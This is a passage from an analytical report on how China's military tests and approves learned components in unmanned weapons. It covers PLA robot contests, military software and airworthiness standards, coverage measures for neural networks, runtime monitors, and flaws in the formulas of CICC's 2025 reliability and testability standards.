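|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 cm (half good, half fair) | 80 | 19 minutes (one-fifth fair, four-fifths poor) | 28 |
| B | 60 cm (fair) | 60 | 12.5 minutes (half good, half fair) | 80 |

If the route is twice as important as speed, its weight is 2/3, and if it is four times as important, its weight is 4/5. The totals at the two ends of the expert's range are:

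Weight 2/3: A = 62.7, B = 66.7

Weight 4/5: A = 69.6, B = 64.0

At the midpoint of the two weights, A wins by 66.1 to 65.3. But B wins at some weights within the expert's range, so the method cannot rank the two vehicles. Fixed weights would have hidden this. Contest judges still have to name a winner, while an approval authority could order more runs.

Like Yan and Liu's grades, the weighted average can hide a dangerous fault. The method is also a research proposal, which does not show that PLA judges have used it.

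### How much a win proves

Contests make it easier to compare systems directly than most published research does, because in research each team chooses its own simulator and opponents. If two robots try to cross the same ditch on the same afternoon and only one succeeds, a buyer can see which did better under those conditions. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the winner's score as an estimate of reliability.

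Suppose 22 equally good vehicles each attempt five tasks once, with a 60% chance of success at each. Any one vehicle has a 7.8% chance of completing all five, but the chance that at least one of the 22 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.078)²², or about 83%. The winner would therefore probably have a perfect record, even though it would fail two tasks in five on average. The more teams enter, the more luck the winner is likely to have had. Only repeated runs by the winner after the contest would correct for this.

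Troop trials can supply more test runs. *第82集团军某旅官兵传承长征精神* (孙 and 王, 2026), a PLA Daily report, describes an equipment trial by a brigade of the 82nd Group Army in late 2025. Unmanned ground vehicles accompanied crewed assault vehicles over ice and snow, by day and by night. The battalion commander recalled that the unmanned equipment was not stable enough and that a delayed command could send a shell outside the target area. Two test vehicles nearly collided when the weather changed.

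Some soldiers argued that they already had enough data and could wait for a clearer night. The commander went ahead, telling them that the trial was preparation for fielding the equipment, and the unit completed dozens of opposed runs. The newspaper article describes an actual trial, but it was meant to praise the unit's courage. 孙 and 王 do not say whether the vehicles had a learned component, and the commander's worry about delayed commands suggests that people controlled the vehicles at least partly. Dozens of runs are also far fewer than the 2,995 failure-free runs that would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

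Contest entrants also design for the rules, and in one national student contest this happened as early as the first edition. The contest's official rules, *第二届全国青少年智能无人系统应用大赛规程* (2026), list two professional societies as organisers and a political-work bureau under the Central Military Commission among the guiding bodies. An expert from Shanghai's defence education association told Lü, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *“智”汇青春 “志”铸国防*, that many teams in the first edition entered commercial products after simple modifications. China Youth Daily's *AI赛场淬炼青年志* (2026) reported that one team won a third prize after assembling parts it had bought online.

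The organisers then gave autonomy more weight, and far more teams brought their own equipment and algorithms in September 2026. Scoring rules can therefore steer developers towards what the military wants, but flawed scoring steers them just as effectively towards the wrong behaviour, such as putting speed ahead of checking a target.

Other PLA contests include an opponent, whereas the mud in Fangshan and the targets in the swarm task do not adapt to a robot's weaknesses. The Air Force's first "Tianxing Cup", for which 306 teams registered, matched algorithms against each other in simulated one-on-one air combat. Rival teams can find weaknesses that a fixed course would miss, but they follow the contest's rules and try to win the match rather than find every way to defeat the other algorithm.

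Publicity affects what outsiders learn from all these events. China Daily was unusually open about the two failures in 2016, but it did not report how many vehicles completed each task. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the winners beat many capable competitors or were the only ones to finish.

### Contests since 2024

The PLA has kept creating contests, though none is clearly a successor to either series. A CSET table based mainly on press reports from 2023 to 2025 lists an "Uncrewed Supremacy" swarm challenge, apparently 无人争锋 again. A unit of the Joint Logistics Support Force and an institute of the Academy of Military Sciences announced an unmanned logistics contest, 全域支援-2024. It took place in August 2024, according to Warrior Maven's *China Performs Attack Training with Robot Dogs Weapons in Western Plateau*.

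The Equipment Development Department became a contest organiser in June 2026, when it and the Central Military Commission's training department ran 蜂影2026, the first contest for small drones open to the whole PLA. The forces sent 69 teams. Xinhua's *“蜂影2026”全军首届小微无人机创新运用挑战赛开赛* (2026) lists assembly, battlefield repair, piloting and the use of several drones together among the contest's subjects. The department's involvement brings the contest close to the people responsible for approving weapons. But the events mainly test the troops who fly and repair the drones, so a good result is weak evidence about what a drone can do by itself.

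An industry contest comes closer to testing learned components. The Chinese Aeronautical Establishment and its partners opened the live stage of the fourth Zhihang Cup for drone algorithms in August 2026. Zhang Shizhuo (2026) of China Youth Daily reported that the organisers chose the live teams from 66 that had entered an online simulation. If the organisers published both sets of results, outsiders could check how well performance in the simulator predicted performance in the air, but only for teams that passed the first stage.

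### From a prize to a purchase

Some PLA announcements offer winners a route towards procurement. According to CSET's survey, the notice for a 2025 contest on cooperation between air, surface and underwater drones promises winners priority in a fast-track equipment arrangement. Organisers of a flight test for very cheap drones said that winners might enter procurement lists. Neither announcement states that a contest result can replace state appraisal or an operational test. Both contests are outside the two main series.

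The evidence that winners of the main series reached the troops is weaker. Longma II, an off-road vehicle that had won the mountain-transport event in 跨越险阻, appeared at the Zhuhai air show in November 2018, according to Army Recognition's *Chinese army organizes Crossing Obstacles 2020 competition for UGVs* (2020). Exhibitors use air shows to find customers, so the vehicle's appearance does not show that the PLA had bought it.

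The robot dog that won group D in 2016 is a similar case. Su Bo, of the China North Vehicle Research Institute, called it a prototype for proving the technology. He told China Daily that the institute had offered the military more than 20 options for developing the robot dogs, and that he hoped the military would use them soon. Global Times (2025) reported that the PLA had used some land-based unmanned systems, including a "robot wolf", in exercises, but the resemblance between the two robots does not establish that the wolf was developed from the dog.

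Nothing in the contest reports shows that a winning entry in either series led to a contract or a fielded weapon. Procurement notices or company filings might contain such evidence, and a classified programme could have adopted a winner's software without any public record.

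## Military software and airworthiness standards applied to learned components

A buyer can write a robustness score into a contract, but the contractor must also follow China's military software standards. These standards assume that engineers can trace each required behaviour to the code that produces it and to a test that checks it. Engineers cannot trace a neural network's learned behaviour this way, because no particular line of its code contains what it learned.

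### The main standards

GJB 5000B is a maturity model that grades military software developers on five ascending levels (罗, 杨 and 徐, 2024, *机载软件标准GJB 5000B与DO-178C对比分析研究*). In a 2025 paper on software support for intelligent weapons, published in the journal of the PLA's Information Engineering University, Chen, Chen and colleagues report that thousands of defence companies have passed certification under the model, and that this has cut defects in military software by 20% and development time by 30%. They give no data to support these figures. Because the model grades developers rather than their products, a company with a high grade can still deliver a badly trained recogniser.

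GJB 438C specifies the documents that developers must write. It took effect on 1 March 2022, according to *GJB 438C—2021解析及应用研究* (王, 2024), which also explains how the standard relates to GJB 5000B and to GJB 2786A, the general requirements for developing military software. *Military software configuration management* (Equipment Development Department, 2021), or GJB 5235A, governs versions and changes and took effect on the same day. Its drafters include an institute of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences and several institutes from the aircraft, space, electronics and shipbuilding industries. The older *General requirements for military software quality assurance* (2013) came from the General Armament Department, which managed PLA equipment before the Equipment Development Department.

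| Standard | Subject | Edition | Public availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GJB 5000B | Developer's maturity | 2021 | Journal articles describe it |
| GJB 438C | Documents | 2021 | Journal articles describe it |
| GJB 2786A | Software development | 2009 | Other documents cite it |
| GJB 5235A | Software versions and changes | 2021 | Full text |
| GJB 439A | Software quality assurance | 2013 | Full text |
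| GJB 3206B | Design changes to equipment in general | 2022 | Full text |

It is uncertain which editions of the military guides to software testing (GJB/Z 141) and software safety are in force. Some testing follows civilian standards. *GB/T 25000.51—2016在军用软件质量特性测试中的应用研究* (杨 and 赵, 2024) applies a national software quality standard to military software, for developers at the third level of GJB 5000B. The State Council and Central Military Commission instructed military projects to use national standards that meet military needs as early as 1984, in *军用标准化管理办法*.

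Missile developers have their own public standard for testing flight software in simulation, the defence industry commission's QJ 2187A (2008). It covers ballistic missiles and launch vehicles, and its tests include simulated faults and joint runs of the guidance and attitude-control systems.

### Airworthiness

Airworthiness is an aircraft's fitness to fly. 罗 and colleagues write that military aviation projects have gradually adopted ideas from civil airworthiness, so airborne software now has to meet DO-178C, an international civil standard, as well as GJB 5000B. DO-178C grades software by the harm its failure could cause, so a network that reads runway signs would face lighter requirements if it only reminded the pilot of a sign than if the aircraft relied on it to avoid a collision.

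China's public rule for civil aviation certification, the Ministry of Transport's *民用航空产品和零部件合格审定规定* (2024), counts software as an aircraft part and lists 14 kinds of certificate and approval. No public text has been clearly identified as its military counterpart, though one may exist, so it is unclear which criteria a military drone with a learned component must meet before the PLA considers it fit to fly.

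The American criteria are easier to identify. The Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and each service's airworthiness authority uses it to decide which criteria apply to an aircraft. It is a guidance handbook, so a contract can't cite it as a requirement.

### One requirement in ordinary software

Suppose a drone may release a weapon only when it has identified the target, it is inside the permitted zone and the operator has given permission. GJB 5235A requires the documents for each stage of development to be traceable to one another. A system specification would contain this rule, a software specification would turn it into a precise condition, and a programmer would write:

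release = identified AND in zone AND permitted

Testers then derive cases from the requirement and check which parts of the code those cases exercise. This is structural coverage. Its strictest common form is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which NASA's *SWE-219* requires for all safety-critical software. Every decision must take every possible outcome, and testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here:

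| Test | Identified | In zone | Permitted | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If the programmer had forgotten to require the operator's permission, the drone would release the weapon in test 4 and the testers would find the mistake. A similar rule with ten conditions would need only 11 tests, although the conditions can combine in 1,024 ways.

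Coverage can also reveal problems in the requirements. NASA's *SWE-189* explains that if part of the code never runs during the tests, a requirement may be missing. For example, a programmer might have added a training mode that releases the weapon without permission. Tests based on the requirements would never run that code, and the coverage gap would lead reviewers to it.

李, 黎 and colleagues (2021) describe a Chinese project of this kind, the guidance software for the Chang'e-5 Moon probe, in *“嫦娥五号”探测器GNC应用软件高可信研制技术*. The team wrote its timing requirements in a formal language that a computer could check, isolated parts of the program to search for defects, and generated tests from diagrams of the software's behaviour. The probe was not a weapon, but the project shows how far Chinese engineers can take the chain from requirements to tests when people write the software's rules.

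### The same requirement in a neural network

The release rule depends on the word "identified", and a trained recogniser supplies that answer. For a simple recogniser like the one used earlier to explain adversarial examples, the code is:

score = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

identified = (score > 0)

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, wᵢ is its weight, and b is a constant that the recogniser also learned. One picture that scores above zero and one that scores below it exercise every line and both outcomes, so two tests achieve 100% MC/DC. If a developer swapped in weights trained to find tractors, two suitable pictures would again achieve 100%, because the code would be the same. A real network has many layers, but it mostly repeats a few simple operations, so a small number of pictures can still cover almost all of its code.

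Developers also cannot trace a requirement to specific parts of a learned component, as they could to lines of code in ordinary software. If the buyer adds a requirement to recognise tanks in snow, the developer adds pictures of tanks in snow to the training data and retrains the recogniser, but no individual weight then represents snow.

The training pictures act as part of the specification, including any mistakes in their labels. If labellers mark a certain truck as a tank, the network learns to identify that truck as a tank. A code review would find nothing wrong, and the network would pass its tests if the test pictures had the same mistake. Civil aviation has the same difficulty because its rules also call for detailed traceability from requirements to design and a useful measure of structural coverage.

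Some ordinary software testing still applies to the code around the neural network. Chen's *Research on Software Test Coverage Analysis Methods Under DO-178C* includes methods for checking data coupling and control coupling, which are the ways one part of a program affects another. Testers could use them to confirm that the recogniser's answer reaches the release rule on time and that an old answer can't authorise a new attack. They can also test the release rule itself as before, by setting "identified" to yes or no. Code written by a language model, such as a release rule, differs from the network because engineers can still read and test it line by line.

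### Measuring coverage inside the network

Researchers have tried to replace code coverage with measures of what happens inside the network. Neuron coverage is the share of its neurons, or small calculating units, that at least one test activates:

Neuron coverage = (neurons activated at least once ÷ all neurons) × 100%

Neuron coverage can also be high after very little testing. If each picture activated a random half of 1,000 neurons, ten pictures would leave only about one neuron unused, for a coverage of 99.9%. But those ten pictures would produce at most ten of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of neurons being on or off.

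Shi, Yin and Shi (2025) write in *Markov model based coverage testing of deep learning software systems* that networks' increasingly diverse behaviour is hard to interpret with existing coverage measures. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics*, Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) examine such measures through metamorphic testing, which checks whether the answers to related inputs compare as they should. For instance, a recogniser should give the same answer after someone slightly brightens a picture. Testers can therefore find some errors without labelling every picture, but they could still miss cases where the recogniser gives the same wrong answer both times.

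Another approach looks for inputs unlike those in the training data. Guo, Tao and Huang use it in *Surprise Adequacy-Guided Deep Neural Network Test Inputs Generation*, which came partly from an industry ministry laboratory for safety-critical software in Nanjing. One common measure of surprise compares two distances between patterns of neuron activity:

Surprise = (distance from the new picture to the nearest training picture of the same class) ÷ (distance from that training picture to the nearest one of another class)

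Suppose the network classifies a new picture as a tank. The picture's pattern is 3 units from that of the nearest training tank, which is 6 units from the pattern of the nearest truck. The surprise score is 3/6, or 0.5. A picture whose pattern is 9 units from that of the same tank would score 1.5, so it would be a more promising test.

*面向智能软件系统的测试用例生成方法综述* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, Nanjing University, 2026) surveys ways of generating test cases for AI software. These methods can help testers find errors, but none of them links a requirement to particular weights. An approval authority that replaced "100% MC/DC" (modified condition/decision coverage) with "100% neuron coverage" would be relying on much weaker evidence, although the figures look alike.

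### Treating the weights as data

A neural network's weights might fit an existing category in civil certification, the parameter data item. This is a set of values that changes how software behaves without changing its program, such as the limits for a particular aircraft. *基于 DO-178C的参数数据项适航审定策略*, a 2025 paper by 钟, 谈 and colleagues at a certification centre of China's civil aviation authority, proposes that certifiers approve embedded data as part of the software and treat separate data as its own item, with its own planning, development and verification.

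Applied to a recogniser, the second option would let the developer keep the approval for the program that runs the network and seek a new one for each set of weights, which would avoid retesting unchanged code. The analogy is limited, though, because an engineer can check that a drone's maximum bank angle should be 30 degrees, but nobody can tell whether one weight among millions should be 0.037. The certifier would still have to judge the weights by the behaviour they produce together.

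GJB 5235A allows similar control of the training data, because its definition of configuration documents can include data as well as source code. A developer could freeze the training pictures and their labels, give them a version number and record every correction. The buyer could set requirements for the data, such as how many pictures must show snow, who checks the labels and which pictures the developer may use only for testing. Reviewers could then inspect the data and its records, although they still could not prove that the network had learned the intended rule.

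Such records would also help after a failure. *GJB 5000B原因分析与问题归零实践* (杨, 王 and 刘, 2024), a paper partly from a PLA representative office in Qingdao, describes how developers analyse and close software problems. Chinese "zeroing" has both technical requirements, which learned components struggle to meet, and management requirements. NUAA's test procedure lists the management requirements as a clear account of events, clear responsibility, completed remedies, serious handling and improved rules. A developer who can show who labelled the pictures and who approved them could meet these requirements even if the mechanism of the error remained unclear.

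### Operating limits, monitors and backup controllers

If testers can't establish that a recogniser works in all conditions, they can approve it for particular ones. For example, they might allow it to support an attack only when visibility exceeds 2 kilometres and the target is within 5 kilometres. Ordinary code can enforce both limits, and testers can check that code with values just below and just above each limit. Developers can record what falls outside the limits under GJB 5235A, which requires them to report known anomalies, explain the consequences and provide a temporary solution.

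A runtime monitor checks the recogniser while it works. It could test whether a picture resembles the training data, whether two sensors agree, or whether the answer is physically possible. If a check fails, the system can pass control to a simple, hand-written backup controller that was tested in the ordinary way. The backup might fly the drone home or prevent a weapon's release.

Suppose a recogniser gets 960 of 1,000 pictures right. Its monitor rejects 90% of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones:

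Accepted answers: 4 wrong + 912 right = 916

Error rate among accepted answers: 4/916 ≈ 0.44%

The error rate falls from 4% to less than half a percent, and the backup takes over 84 times. These figures hold only if the monitor keeps catching errors at the same rate. An enemy decoy that looks exactly like the tanks in the training data could fool both the recogniser and the monitor, so a monitor that relies on a different sensor is more valuable than a second network trained on the same pictures.

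A safe backup action may not exist. Withholding fire protects civilians from a mistaken attack, but it could be fatal for a ship defending itself against a missile. The requirement would have to state whether a mistaken attack or a failure to fire is worse in each mission.

Monitors also need computing power on board. Chen, Chen and colleagues write that a single drone in a swarm can collect only simple flight data and relies on remote computers to analyse faults across the group. This analysis takes seconds, but in combat it is needed within milliseconds. If a monitor had a one-second delay, a drone flying at 50 metres per second would travel 50 metres before the backup took over, so the monitor would be of little use. The researchers add that deep-learning tools for diagnosing faults in shipboard software are slow, make too many mistakes and perform poorly on noisy data. Those tools look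 for software faults and do not supervise targeting, but similar weaknesses in a monitor would undermine the case for approval.

*Research progress of AI-based avionics system certification for airworthiness compliance* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from the Civil Aviation University of China, recommends ways to show compliance at each stage of the life cycle. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's March 2024 guidance for civil aviation emphasizes suitable data and defined operating conditions. It covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. A weapon that selects targets by itself would fall outside that scope even if no enemy were trying to deceive it.

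### Approval after retraining

GJB 5235A requires a new version number after any change to a controlled item. If the change affects an approved baseline, the developer must also create a new baseline. Before a change is approved, the developer must assess its effects on technical performance, interfaces and use. After delivery, organisations that use and maintain the software must follow the same rules. If the standard applied to a drone's software, a unit that retrained the drone in the field would therefore be making a controlled change.

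The standard's forms reflect older kinds of software. The standard traces changes to mistakes or gaps in requirements, flaws in design and errors in code. Its sample report lets an engineer mark a change as affecting the development environment, the program, the database, the documents or something else. A developer might retrain a vehicle-recognition model because an enemy has repainted its vehicles, which is none of the listed causes. The engineer could record this under "database" or "other", but reviewers would learn little from the form about what to retest.

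Chen, Chen and colleagues write that hardware eventually wears out, while software's failure rate falls towards a limit as engineers correct mistakes, provided they add no new ones. Retraining makes it hard to avoid adding new mistakes. They report that Russian engineers used battlefield data to raise the Lancet-3 attack drone's accuracy in recognising armoured vehicles from 65% to 89% by 2025.

Such a gain could conceal new failures. Suppose testers show both versions the same 1,000 vehicles, and the old version recognises 650 and the new one 890. The new version might have recognised 300 vehicles that the old one missed, but missed 60 that the old one recognised. If those 60 were all of one type, the drone might now miss nearly all vehicles of that type, even though its average rose by 24 percentage points. Testers should therefore report new errors separately for each type of target. If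 299 independent pictures of one type produced no new errors, testers could be 95% confident that the update had introduced errors in fewer than 1% of such pictures.

The size of an update is a poor guide to how much testing it needs, because even a small file can change a model's answers for many pictures. Chen, Chen and colleagues praise a technique that sends only the changed parts of a model and cuts the data transferred by 83%.

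The simplest safeguard is to freeze the weights during service and release a new version only after renewed tests. GJB 5235A supports this by requiring developers to keep earlier versions recoverable, so a unit could return to the old weights if an update failed. It also requires that developers can rebuild the software environment. To repeat the training, they would need to save the data, tools, settings and random starting values, because different starting values can produce different weights. But frozen weights may become outdated as the enemy changes.

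### Whether a GJB covers machine learning

None of the GJB standards described above is known to contain specific rules for machine learning, and GJB 5235A has no clause on training or learned models. These standards are only a small part of the GJB collection, so this is weak evidence that no such rules exist. A standard for a particular missile could set requirements for that missile's recogniser without mentioning machine learning in its title, and a relevant GJB could also be secret.

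Not every GJB is secret, however. Code of China's *Professional Standard List* offers GJB 4848A-2020, on inspection tests for naval guns, for $645. Voluntary standards already address learning systems directly, including CICC's T/CICC 35019-2025 on making complex intelligent systems testable, but they don't have the force of a GJB.

Chen, Chen and colleagues, who call the PLA "our military", state that it had issued no standards or guidance manuals for software support and still struggled to build an effective capability. Their complaint is about maintaining military software in general, so a GJB on approving learned components could still exist.

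## The 2025 society standards for complex intelligent systems

The public GJB software standards have no known rules for machine learning, but several of CICC's voluntary standards, known as society standards (团体标准), cover it. The most detailed is the reliability standard, T/CICC 35012-2025, which took effect on 12 September 2025 and contains 36 formulas and 18 kinds of test.

### The drafters and the scope

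Seventeen organisations drafted the reliability standard, and Beihang University is listed first. Besides the ordnance, shipbuilding and electronics bodies mentioned earlier, they include aviation institutes, an airline maintenance company and the University of Warwick in Britain.

Two of the 31 individual drafters share names with Cheng Yang and Hongxiao Liu, who helped develop the fault simulation method of Yang and colleagues. They are probably the same people, because their shipbuilding institute is also on the list. Their method can represent a strike command, so some of the drafters had evidently thought about armed systems.

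The standard covers any complex intelligent system that works in an open, uncertain environment, which could be an armed drone, a power grid or a farm robot. It does not mention weapons or require readers to apply any GJB.

### Requirements for data, model and platform

CICC divides an intelligent system into data, model and platform. In a drone's target recogniser, the data include the training images and the live camera images. The model is the network with its weights and settings, and the platform is the computer, sensors and supporting software. The division helps testers trace a mistake to its cause, because a wrong label, a badly trained network and an overheated processor could all produce the same one.

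Chinese standards use 应 ("shall") for requirements, 宜 ("should") for recommendations and 可 ("may") for options. The table gives the main requirements and recommendations.

| Subject | Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Include noise, abnormal samples and combined interference | Set a minimum share of extreme samples |
| Test data | Include extreme, complex and boundary conditions | Build a scenario library and measure coverage |
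| Confidence | Report a calibrated confidence or uncertainty, and set a response to low confidence | Recheck the calibration regularly |
| Decline in service | Monitor for it, set alarm thresholds and plan automatic responses | Find the root cause and retest |
| Versions | Record the model, data and settings, and keep at least one stable version ready | Release new versions gradually |
| Critical tasks | Use redundant models or models of different types | None |

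CICC presents all 18 kinds of test, including those that use adversarial examples, as methods that testers may use. Anyone who claims to follow the standard must test the system with noise, missing data and abnormal inputs, but could apparently leave out deliberate attacks.

The PLA's procedures respond to design changes. CICC also requires a new evaluation when the data drifts, performance declines or the setting changes, which would fill a gap in the PLA's procedures.

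Detecting the decline would be harder in war than in a factory. CICC suggests combining the recent error rate with measures of calibration, changes in the data and delays. A drone can automatically record changes in its camera images, but troops often would not know the error rate because they may never learn whether a vehicle they destroyed was a tank.

CICC's examples of automatic responses to a decline in performance include retraining, returning to an earlier version and operating with reduced functions. Automatic retraining would conflict with the rule in GJB 5235A that developers must assess a change before anyone approves it. Returning to an earlier version makes sense if a faulty update caused the decline, but if the enemy has changed its camouflage, the older network will probably be no better.

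For critical tasks, the system could combine the answers of two different kinds of neural network. Suppose each network misidentifies 4% of vehicles. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 0.16% of the time. If a quarter of each network's errors have a shared cause, such as a gap in the training pictures, the figure is much higher:

0.25 × 4% + (0.75 × 4%)² ≈ 1.1%

This calculation uses the beta-factor model, one of CICC's optional methods. Shared errors make up nearly all of the total, so using different training data may help more than using different network designs.

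### Knowing when the system is unsure

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the vehicles that a recogniser calls tanks with 80% confidence, about 80% should be tanks. The reliability standard names expected calibration error (ECE) as a measure of this but gives no formula. The formula appears in CICC's *Technical requirements for functional safety of complex intelligent systems* (2025). Testers sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate:

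ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the number of answers and nₘ is the number in group m. Suppose a recogniser gives 900 answers with an average confidence of 96%, of which 93% are right. It gives another 100 with an average confidence of 60%, of which 45% are right:

ECE = 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 15% = 4.2%

If the system sends the 100 uncertain answers to an operator who corrects every mistake, the operator fixes 55 errors. The other 63 are among the confident answers, which nobody checks. The required response to low confidence would therefore correct fewer than half of the errors. A successful decoy may also cause the network to give a wrong answer with high confidence.

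A well-calibrated recogniser can still be inaccurate. One that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE of zero.

CICC separates two sources of uncertainty because they need different remedies. Random uncertainty comes from noise, such as haze or a blurred image, and more training will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and training on suitable new images can reduce it.

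Training several networks and comparing their outputs can help show whether uncertainty comes from an ambiguous picture or from too little training data. If five networks all give a vehicle a 50% chance of being a tank, the picture is probably ambiguous. If three give 95% and two give 5%, their training data probably included too few pictures of that kind.

For numerical outputs such as distance, CICC suggests checking how often the true value falls within the range the system reports, and how wide that range is. Testers need both figures because a reported range of 0 to 100 kilometres would nearly always contain the true value but would be too wide to use for aiming.

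### Measuring one recogniser

The simplest of the reliability measures is the probability of failure on demand:

Probability of failure on demand = (failed requests ÷ all requests) × 100%

Suppose testers ask a recogniser to identify 1,000 vehicles. Their test contains more clear weather than the buyer expects in use.

| Condition | Expected share in use | Test pictures | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
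| Clear | 50% | 800 | 8 (1%) |
| Rain | 30% | 150 | 9 (6%) |
| Smoke | 20% | 50 | 15 (30%) |

The recogniser makes 32 errors, so its probability of failure on demand is 3.2%. With the expected mix of conditions, the same error rates would give:

0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.2 × 30% = 8.3%

CICC includes a check for this kind of mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the expected share of each condition and Q is its share in the test, the divergence is:

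D = Σ P × ln(P/Q)

D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.15) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) ≈ 0.25

The divergence would be zero if the two mixes matched. A positive result does not show whether the test was too easy or too hard, since either too little or too much smoke would produce one. If the test contained no smoke, the divergence would be infinite, which is a useful warning, but it would give no warning about a condition that nobody had listed, such as dust.

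CICC does not specify the base of the logarithm, so a buyer who wants to set a maximum divergence must also specify the base. With base 2, the same mismatch gives a divergence of 0.36.

For measurements such as distance, CICC uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 70% of the test targets are within 5 kilometres but the buyer expects only 40% to be that close, the gap is at least 30 percentage points.

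The failure formula does not include a margin of error. Fifteen errors in 50 smoke pictures are compatible with a true error rate between about 18% and 45%. A contractor could also report a failure probability of 0% after ten successful requests.

Buyers also need to know whether the test pictures were new to the network. CICC measures the overlap between two datasets as the number of shared samples divided by the size of the smaller set. If 100 of the 1,000 test pictures also appeared in a larger training set, the overlap is 10%, and the network may have memorised those 100. Neighbouring frames of one video would count as different samples, so CICC also requires developers to separate such data by time or subject.

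For systems in continuous use, CICC measures the mean time between all faults and between faults caused by the model. Suppose a drone flies for 600 hours, breaks down three times and misidentifies 32 vehicles. The mean time between faults is 200 hours if only breakdowns count, but about 17 hours if misidentifications count too. CICC assumes that users have a uniform definition of a fault but does not provide one. The mean time between model faults would be harder to establish, because engineers may not know whether the camera or the network caused a mistake.

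### Errors in the formulas

CICC multiplies the mean time between faults by 100%, although the result is in hours. Strictly, this changes nothing because 100% equals 1, but a careless reader could report 200 hours as 20,000%. Other mistakes could mislead a buyer more seriously:

- CICC describes reliability as the chance of running without a fault for a given time, but its formula divides successful missions by all missions and leaves out the time. If 18 of 20 two-hour missions succeed, the result is 90%. With a constant risk of failure, the chance of lasting ten hours would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.
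- Validation loss should show how well a model handles data kept out of its training. CICC defines its terms using the training set, so a network that had memorised its training pictures would score well.
- The measure of data accuracy is the variance around the data's own average. A rangefinder that always reads 500 metres too far would have no variance and appear perfect.
- The formulas for precision and recall in a ranked list are the same. If a system puts eight real threats in its top ten and there are 20 in all, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. CICC's formulas give 80% for both.

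An experienced engineer would probably notice these mistakes, but two laboratories could correct them differently and report different results for the same system. A contract should therefore state the formulas in full.

### A grade for testability

A second standard covers how easily testers can examine a system. CICC's *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* (2025), numbered T/CICC 35019-2025, took effect on 20 November. It lists nine properties to assess, including whether testers can observe what happens inside the system, control its inputs, test its parts separately, reproduce results and diagnose faults.

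Testers convert the measures to a scale from 0 to 1, and experts choose weights to suit the system. The weighted total determines a grade from A (at least 0.90) to E (below 0.60). Grade C, which starts at 0.70, meets basic testing needs, while Grade E does not meet the standard. The reliability standard has no comparable pass mark for any of its measures.

As with Yan and Liu's autonomy grades, a system with a serious weakness can still get a good total. If all nine properties are weighted equally, a system that scores 0.95 on eight and zero on diagnosis gets 0.84, a B, even though it could not complete "zeroing" after a failed military test.

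Some measures can also give a higher score to a contractor who plans fewer tests. Scenario coverage is the number of planned critical scenarios that testers ran, divided by the number they planned. A contractor who plans five scenarios and runs them all scores 100%, while one who plans 500 and runs 450 scores 90%. CICC calculates coverage of attack methods the same way. A buyer would therefore need to approve the plan before testing begins.

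This standard has drafting faults too. Its formula for the probability that live data contaminate a test counts the cases in which the data stayed out, so a system that always kept them out would be given a 100% probability of contamination. The clauses on data privacy and drift contain text about automating tasks instead.

A system could earn an A for testability and then fail every test, because the grade measures only how well testers can examine it.

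### Older and related standards

Chinese work on testing learned components began well before these standards. T/CESA 1026-2018, from the electronics industry's standardisation association (CESA), covers the assessment of deep-learning algorithms. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists it in *Brief introduction to the Model and Algorithm Working Group* among the achievements of a group led by Wu Wenjun of Beihang, with deputies from the technology companies Baidu and Megvii. CESA also issued *Quality elements and testing methods of machine learning model and system* (2019).

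A national standard on evaluating deep-learning algorithms, *GB/T 45225-2025* (2025), is now in force. CICC's reliability and testability standards both list it in their bibliographies, as background reading and not as a requirement. The reliability standard also lists a 2018 specification with the same title as T/CESA 1026. It therefore draws on civilian work on algorithms, and adds requirements for the computer platform and for a system's whole service life.

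CICC numbers these two standards as part of a wider series that includes its *Belief reliability terms* (2025). CICC has separate standards for ordinary software, including *Technical requirements for functional safety of complex software systems* (2025) and *Technical requirements for anti-radiation complex software systems* (2025).

The functional safety standard for intelligent systems adds two ideas that could help with certification. One is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The other is a measure of human control, the time between a system's request for help and a person's first stable, effective action. If the response takes 4.5 seconds, a drone flying at 50 metres per second travels 225 metres in that time. CICC gives a formula for the response time but sets no maximum.

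### Military connections and legal force

The series divides up quality much as China's defence industry does for equipment. The industry's engineers usually count six general quality characteristics (通用质量特性): reliability, maintainability, testability, supportability, safety and environmental adaptability. CICC has standards for intelligent systems on all of these except supportability. Yang Shunkun is listed first among the drafters of all five standards, so they may reflect one group's approach more than an industry-wide consensus.

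Two of the five standards refer directly to military standards. CICC's *Technical requirements for environmental adaptability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) takes four of its measures from GJB 451B, a glossary of equipment quality terms, and bases its definitions of temperature and electromagnetic adaptability on GJB requirements for new weapons. It refers to the buyer and contractor as 订购方 and 承制方, the usual terms in Chinese military procurement. Its examples of use include task assignment for drone formations, factory control and delivery routes.

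CICC's *复杂智能系统维护性技术要求* (2025), the maintainability standard, requires readers to apply three GJB standards together with the reliability standard. One of the three is the 2005 edition of the quality glossary, but the environmental standard uses the 2021 edition.

These references show that military quality standards influenced the series. Proof that the PLA uses the series would have to come from something like a tender, a contract or a GJB that requires it. The reliability and testability standards do not mention any weapons programme.

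Under China's Standardization Law, members of an association can agree to use its standards, and others can adopt them voluntarily. The law leaves military standards to separate rules. The word "shall" in T/CICC 35012 therefore binds a contractor only if the contractor has accepted the standard, for example by signing a contract that includes it.

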